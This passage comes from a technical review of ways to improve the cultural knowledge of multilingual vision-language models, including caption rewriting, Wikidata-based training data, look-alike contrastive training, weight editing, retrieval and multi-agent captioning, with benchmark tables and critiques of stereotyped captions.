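They collected a reference set of 9,666 photographs with both English and native captions. For each new photograph, they found the most similar reference photograph and gave the model Llama 3.2 its English caption and an English translation of its native caption. Llama used the difference between the two as a guide for rewriting the new photograph's English caption. In one case, the native caption mentioned a snowboarder's blue clothing, so Llama added a skier's red hat to the new caption. A translation model then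 translated the rewritten caption into Japanese or German.

Buettner and colleagues then fine-tuned mCLIP. Each time a photograph came up in training, they chose at random between its original caption and the rewritten one. The table gives mean recall on native captions.

| Training captions | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated English | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| With paraphrases written without the picture | 40.2 | 37.6 |
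| With rewrites based on the picture alone | 40.4 | 38.2 |
| With rewrites based on the picture and a native example | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Native | 44.7 | 38.8 |

Rewriting with native examples closed 44% of the gap to native captions in Japanese and all of it in German. Combining all three kinds of rewrite closed 56% of the Japanese gap. The native score is not a true upper limit, because the rewritten sets had at least two captions per photograph and the native set had only one. Rewriting with native examples scored only 0.8 points higher in Japanese and 0.6 points higher in German than rewriting from the picture alone.

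In German, the method has little practical advantage. It needed 9,666 native captions as examples, and training directly on the same number of native captions gave the same score. It is more useful in Japanese, where 9,666 native captions helped to rewrite 73,117 others.

In the 2024 study by Buettner and Kovashka, native German captions beat machine translations by 5.0 points, but in the new study the gap was only 1.4 points before any rewriting. The new study allowed longer translations, which improved their quality, so much of the earlier gap probably came from poor translation.

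The guided rewrites still left many individual failures. Buettner and colleagues collected the searches in which a model trained on native captions found the right item in its top ten but a model trained on translations did not. On these searches, mean recall with the guided rewrites was 15.1 in Japanese and 13.9 in German, compared with 58.9 and 55.0 for the models trained on native captions.

The benefit of native Japanese examples also did not carry over to other languages. On Chinese and Czech captions, the model trained with them did slightly worse than the one trained on rewrites without examples. Each language may therefore need its own native captions.

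### Adding cultural facts and pictures

In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) added new images and text together. They started with Wikidata, a public database of facts, and selected people, places, foods and other entities linked to 42 countries. They downloaded up to three images of each from Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, a free image collection.

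Templates turned the facts into questions and answers in 39 languages. A question might ask where "this person" was born, and only the answer gives the person's name, so the model has to use the picture. Language models made the wording more natural and added background to the answers. Vision-language models then removed examples whose picture did not match the text. The resulting dataset, CulturalGround, has about 22 million open-ended questions.

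Nyandwi and colleagues used 13 million of these and 5 million multiple-choice questions to fine-tune Pangea-7B, an open multilingual model. They mixed in 5.8 million general examples to preserve its other abilities. Training the new model, CulturalPangea, took 720 hours of computing time on H100 chips, far less than training a model from scratch would take.

| Test | Pangea-7B | CulturalPangea | Gain |
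|---|---|---|---|
| CVQA, cultural questions | 56.9 | 59.1 | 2.2 |
| MaRVL, cultural reasoning | 78.7 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| ALM-Bench, cultural questions | 59.9 | 63.5 | 3.6 |
| MERLIN, recognising entities | 66.0 | 81.1 | 15.1 |
| MaXM, general questions | 53.3 | 53.9 | 0.6 |
| M3Exam, exam questions | 42.0 | 46.7 | 4.7 |
| XM100, captioning | 29.7 | 36.9 | 7.2 |

The average gain was 5.0 points, or 3.3 without MERLIN, the test closest to the training task. The gain on exam questions was larger than on any of the three tests of cultural understanding. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra practice with multilingual questions about pictures. Training Pangea-7B for just as long on general questions would show how much.

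The captioning gain is large, but XM100 comes from Crossmodal-3600, where many photographs show ordinary things such as cars. A higher score there does not establish that the model names local dishes or clothes more often.

Nyandwi and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, so none of the gains came from better image vectors. The encoder must already have captured enough about many of these entities for the rest of the model to learn their names. This fits the evidence that models often fail to connect image features with the right word. But the new facts came with new pictures, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

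On ALM-Bench, some of the largest gains were in languages with little training data, including 15.0 points in Sinhala. Accuracy also rose by an average of 3.3 points in 17 languages that CulturalGround does not contain. It rose from 64.4% to 71.8% on heritage but hardly changed on festivals. Wikidata records who designed a building more readily than how people behave at a celebration. It also has more entities and images for richer countries such as Japan, so CulturalGround reproduces part of the imbalance it is meant to correct.

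### Training dual encoders on look-alikes

Dual encoders are ordinarily trained with random mismatched pairs, so they rarely have to distinguish similar things from different cultures. *CultureCLIP* describes a dataset of such look-alikes. One pair might be Yuelao, the Chinese god of marriage, and Taishang Laojun, a Daoist deity. Both appear as old men, but Yuelao carries a red thread and Taishang Laojun has an alchemist's furnace.

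The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL selected or proposed the concepts, matched them into pairs and wrote captions that mention the distinguishing details. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 then produced the pictures. For a picture I with the correct text T, the training penalty is

−log [exp(s(I, T)/τ) / (Σ exp(s(I, Tₖ)/τ) + Σ exp(s(I, T′ₖ)/τ))]

where s is similarity and τ is a fixed number that controls how sharply the penalty responds to differences. The first sum covers the correct texts of all the pictures in the batch, and the second covers the texts of their look-alikes. The researchers applied this penalty both to full captions and to the concepts' names, and trained small added matrices while keeping CLIP's original weights fixed.

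With 100,000 generated examples, accuracy at choosing the right description of a local item rose from 63.98% to 69.47%. On CROPE, another test of cultural concepts, it rose from 74.69% to 78.84%. It barely changed on the version of GlobalRG's retrieval test where models choose between countries, going from 78.22% to 78.60%, and general retrieval did not get worse.

The largest gain depends on the settings. When the researchers changed the relative weight of names and captions, the result fell from 69.47% to 65.93% or 67.12%. Larger added matrices reduced it to 65.29%, only 1.3 points above the original CLIP.

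One version did much worse than CLIP, scoring about 46% on local items and 50% on retrieval. The researchers attribute this partly to training it without look-alikes. But another version trained without look-alikes scored 66.95% when they updated only the added matrices, so a more likely cause is training all of CLIP's weights on a narrow set of generated data.

### Do generated pictures import the generator's bias?

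Generated pictures remove the need to collect photographs, but a model trained on them could learn the generator's mistakes. Experts rated a sample of *CultureCLIP*'s pictures for cultural accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Pictures of daily life averaged 4.1, but art and architecture averaged 2.9, even after automatic filtering. Qwen2.5-VL, which did the filtering, had rated those two categories about 4. Its errors could enter the dataset at several stages, because it also helped choose the concepts and wrote the captions.

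Other studies show which mistakes to expect. *Culture in Action* (2025) tested three generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, on pictures of social activities. Some pictures contained invented details, such as real elephants for a game called "elephant ant man", and others exaggerated features such as batik clothing. *SoS* (2026) reports that another generator, FLUX, produced 61.9% of a list of Chinese visual stereotypes when prompted in Chinese, and none of the Finnish ones. The list is less complete for some languages, so this comparison is weak evidence of which culture the generator treats worse.

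Such pictures could reduce naming errors but add visual-data bias. Filtering out about a quarter of *CultureCLIP*'s pictures changed accuracy on local items by only 0.2 points, so the test may not be sensitive to these flaws, or the filter may have missed them. A better check would use photographs of people in Indonesia wearing ordinary shirts. If training on generated pictures made a model less likely to match these photographs with Indonesia, the model would have learned the stereotype.

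### Editing a model's weights

For a model that knows about an instrument but cannot name it in a photograph, a small change to its weights might be enough. Nikandrou and colleagues tested several ways of making such edits, using one labelled photograph per concept. These are results for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, in percent:

| Method | Names the edited photograph | Names another photograph | Keeps answers about unrelated pictures | Answers facts from the picture |
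|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last layer | 100.0 | 70.3 | 84.4 | 15.6 |
| MEND, a network that predicts weight changes | 93.1 | 85.9 | 80.8 | 13.8 |
| GRACE, a store of separate corrections | 100.0 | 6.4 | 99.2 | 17.0 |
| WISE, a second set of edited weights | 100.0 | 96.1 | 57.4 | 14.2 |
| IKE, examples added to the prompt | 96.8 | 96.4 | 29.9 | 23.2 |

All five methods corrected the original error, but each had a weakness. GRACE applied a correction only to inputs very close to the edited one, so it rarely helped with a second photograph. WISE and IKE handled new photographs well but changed many unrelated answers.

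Teaching the model an object's name also did little to improve its answers to factual questions about the object. In a sample of 422 such questions about edited concepts, 366 answers stayed the same, 35 became correct and 21 became wrong. The model may have lacked some of these facts, since it correctly answered only 39.3% of CulturalBind's factual questions even when given the name. Another possible reason is that the model identifies the object in its later layers, after the layers that recall facts.

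Repeated editing caused further problems. After a long series of edits to the smaller Qwen3-VL model, one method that retrained the connector between encoder and backbone got 53.6% of the most recently edited concepts right but only 8.8% of the earliest. WISE did poorly on both. Editing could therefore correct a few important names with little computation, but these methods cannot yet supply missing knowledge of hundreds of dishes and instruments.

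### Giving the model reference text

A system can also look up information each time it answers, without changing the model. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 models on CVQA and on WorldCuisines, a set of questions about food. For each question, the system retrieved five passages from Wikipedia.

Searching with a caption of the picture gave worse results than no retrieval. If the caption says "yellow rice", the search may miss chitranna, an Indian lemon rice. Searching with the picture and the question together helped small models, but the largest models did as well or better without it.

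Anugraha and colleagues also rated the relevance of the retrieved passages. On CVQA, models given highly relevant passages corrected 80% to 90% of their errors and kept nearly all their right answers. With irrelevant passages, they kept only 40% to 60% of their right answers. Retrieved passages misled larger models less often, but also corrected their errors less often.

These results may be better than a real system would achieve. Anugraha and colleagues built their Wikipedia collection partly by searching for the correct answers, so it was more likely to contain the right article.

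They then tested whether evidence in the local language helps by giving models an ideal passage either in English or in translation. For languages with little training data, translating the passage lowered CVQA accuracy by up to 32.4 points in Qwen2.5-VL 32B, and by up to 28.8 points even in Pangea, which was trained on many languages. Translating only the instructions had a much smaller effect, usually 1 to 2 points in well-resourced languages.

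The ideal CVQA passages were captions written by a model that had been given the correct answer. The tested models therefore failed to use evidence that closely reflected the answer. But the translated passages contained the same information as the English ones, so the test does not show whether articles written in Sinhala contain facts missing from English Wikipedia. Where they do, translating those articles into English for the model may work better than supplying the originals.

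### Retrieval for clothes and recipes

Retrieval can supply vocabulary for captions as well as facts for answers. In *Zero-Shot Captioning for Cultural Heritage*, Yotolembah, Yudistira and Setyawan (2026) built a captioning system for traditional Indonesian clothing from 3,800 photographs, 100 from each of 38 provinces. They trained it on 24 provinces and tested it on eight others. For each test photograph, the system retrieved the five most similar captions from the training provinces and used them to write a new one.

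Retrieval raised the system's METEOR score, which measures overlap with reference captions, from 0.39 to 0.49. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because Yotolembah and colleagues trained the system to use retrieved captions and then switched them off to get the lower score. Copying the most similar caption scored 0.42. Human raters gave the system's captions 4.4 out of 5 for cultural accuracy, compared with 3.6 for InstructBLIP, a general model not specially trained on Indonesian clothing.

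In one example, the system named Acehnese wedding clothes correctly, although it had no captions from Aceh. Yotolembah and colleagues attribute this to captions from related provinces. The same process could also lead the system to use one province's terms for another's clothes. Yotolembah and colleagues recommend that experts check the captions before museums use them.

Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Cross-modal Representation Bias for Multicultural Image-to-Recipe Retrieval*, address information that a photograph cannot show. A picture of a finished dish may not reveal its spices or whether the cook marinated the meat. Their system predicts ingredients and cooking actions, then adds vectors for both to the picture's vector:

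similarity = recipe · (picture + ingredients + actions)

One system takes extra vectors from a separate dictionary for each culture. The Vietnamese dictionary can include rice paper, for example, and the Indian one tempering spices in hot oil. This could help distinguish recipes that produce similar-looking dishes. But the system must select the right dictionary, and it may add typical ingredients that a particular cook left out.

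### Captions written by several agents

Bai, Borah and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Many*, had five copies of LLaVA-1.5 work together on a caption. One generated questions about the picture. Three played people from China, India and Romania and discussed the picture in three rounds, and the fifth combined their summaries. The method changes only the text each copy receives.

The agents' captions contained an average of 26.0 different words from a list of cultural terms, compared with 14.6 for a single copy of LLaVA and 15.6 for the highest-scoring human annotators. But people judged only 60.2% of the agents' captions correct, compared with 64.6% for the single model and 94.5% for human captions. Bai and colleagues suggest that one agent's invented details influenced the others. In one case, the final caption mentioned a person who was not in the picture.

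Prompting the agents in Chinese, Hindi and Romanian produced fewer cultural words than the other prompts did. Fine-tuning a single model on captioned Wikipedia images from the three cultures produced most of the increase, with 23.2 words per caption. The agents took 47 hours to caption the dataset on one graphics chip, while the fine-tuned model took 54 hours, including 12 for training. The fine-tuned model would be faster on later images because it is already trained.

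### The risk of stereotyped or over-specific captions

A system built to mention culture may do so when nothing in the picture supports it. For example, it might describe any woman in a red sari as an Indian bride. This caption is stereotyped because it relies on a typical image of India, and over-specific because the picture may not show a wedding.

Bai and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. On the two datasets with more cultural content, their agents were about as accurate as the single model or slightly better. On GeoDE, which shows everyday objects, the agents' captions were correct 40 percentage points less often than human captions, and the single model's 25 points less often. The agents may have looked for cultural meaning in ordinary things. The evidence is limited because people checked only about 90 pictures across all three datasets.

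Models can also exaggerate typical features without such a remedy. Jiang and colleagues generated pictures from descriptions of museum objects and tested how often their recogniser identified the recorded culture. It did so more often from the generated pictures than from the photographs for objects from the Americas (by 7.8 points), East Asia (6.4) and the ancient Mediterranean (5.2), but less often for European objects (by 1.8 points). The descriptions may have emphasised typical features more for non-European objects, though the image generator could also have added them.

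Avoiding cultural terms does not necessarily make a caption neutral, because a model that leaves out a local name may use another culture's interpretation instead. A single LLaVA model, for example, associated bells in a picture from India with Christmas.

Better remedies arguably teach particular facts instead of general impressions of a country. CulturalGround links a picture of a specific temple to recorded facts about that temple, which should make a model less likely to treat all temples in the country as alike. However, language models added background to CulturalGround's answers, which may have reintroduced some stereotypes. CulturalPangea's benchmark scores would not reveal this, because they measure knowledge and captioning.

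People also disagree about which stereotypes are harmful. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), groups from different countries judged generated pictures of their own cultures. Ugandan evaluators thought stereotyped pictures could harm tourism. Swiss evaluators thought the opposite, because the pictures matched an idealised image that Switzerland promotes to visitors. A single list of forbidden features would therefore not suit everyone, and people from the culture shown need a say in what counts as a fault.

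The choice of score may matter as much as the choice of remedy. Counting cultural words rewards a system for adding them, even when they are inaccurate. *Culture in Action* instead measures invented and exaggerated details separately from correct ones. Using these measurements to edit generated pictures made them more like real photographs of the activity. A similar score for captions would check each cultural claim against the picture and subtract points for unsupported ones.

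Captions could also express uncertainty. "Rice with meat, possibly makloube" gives the reader a name to look up and still describes the dish correctly if the name is wrong.
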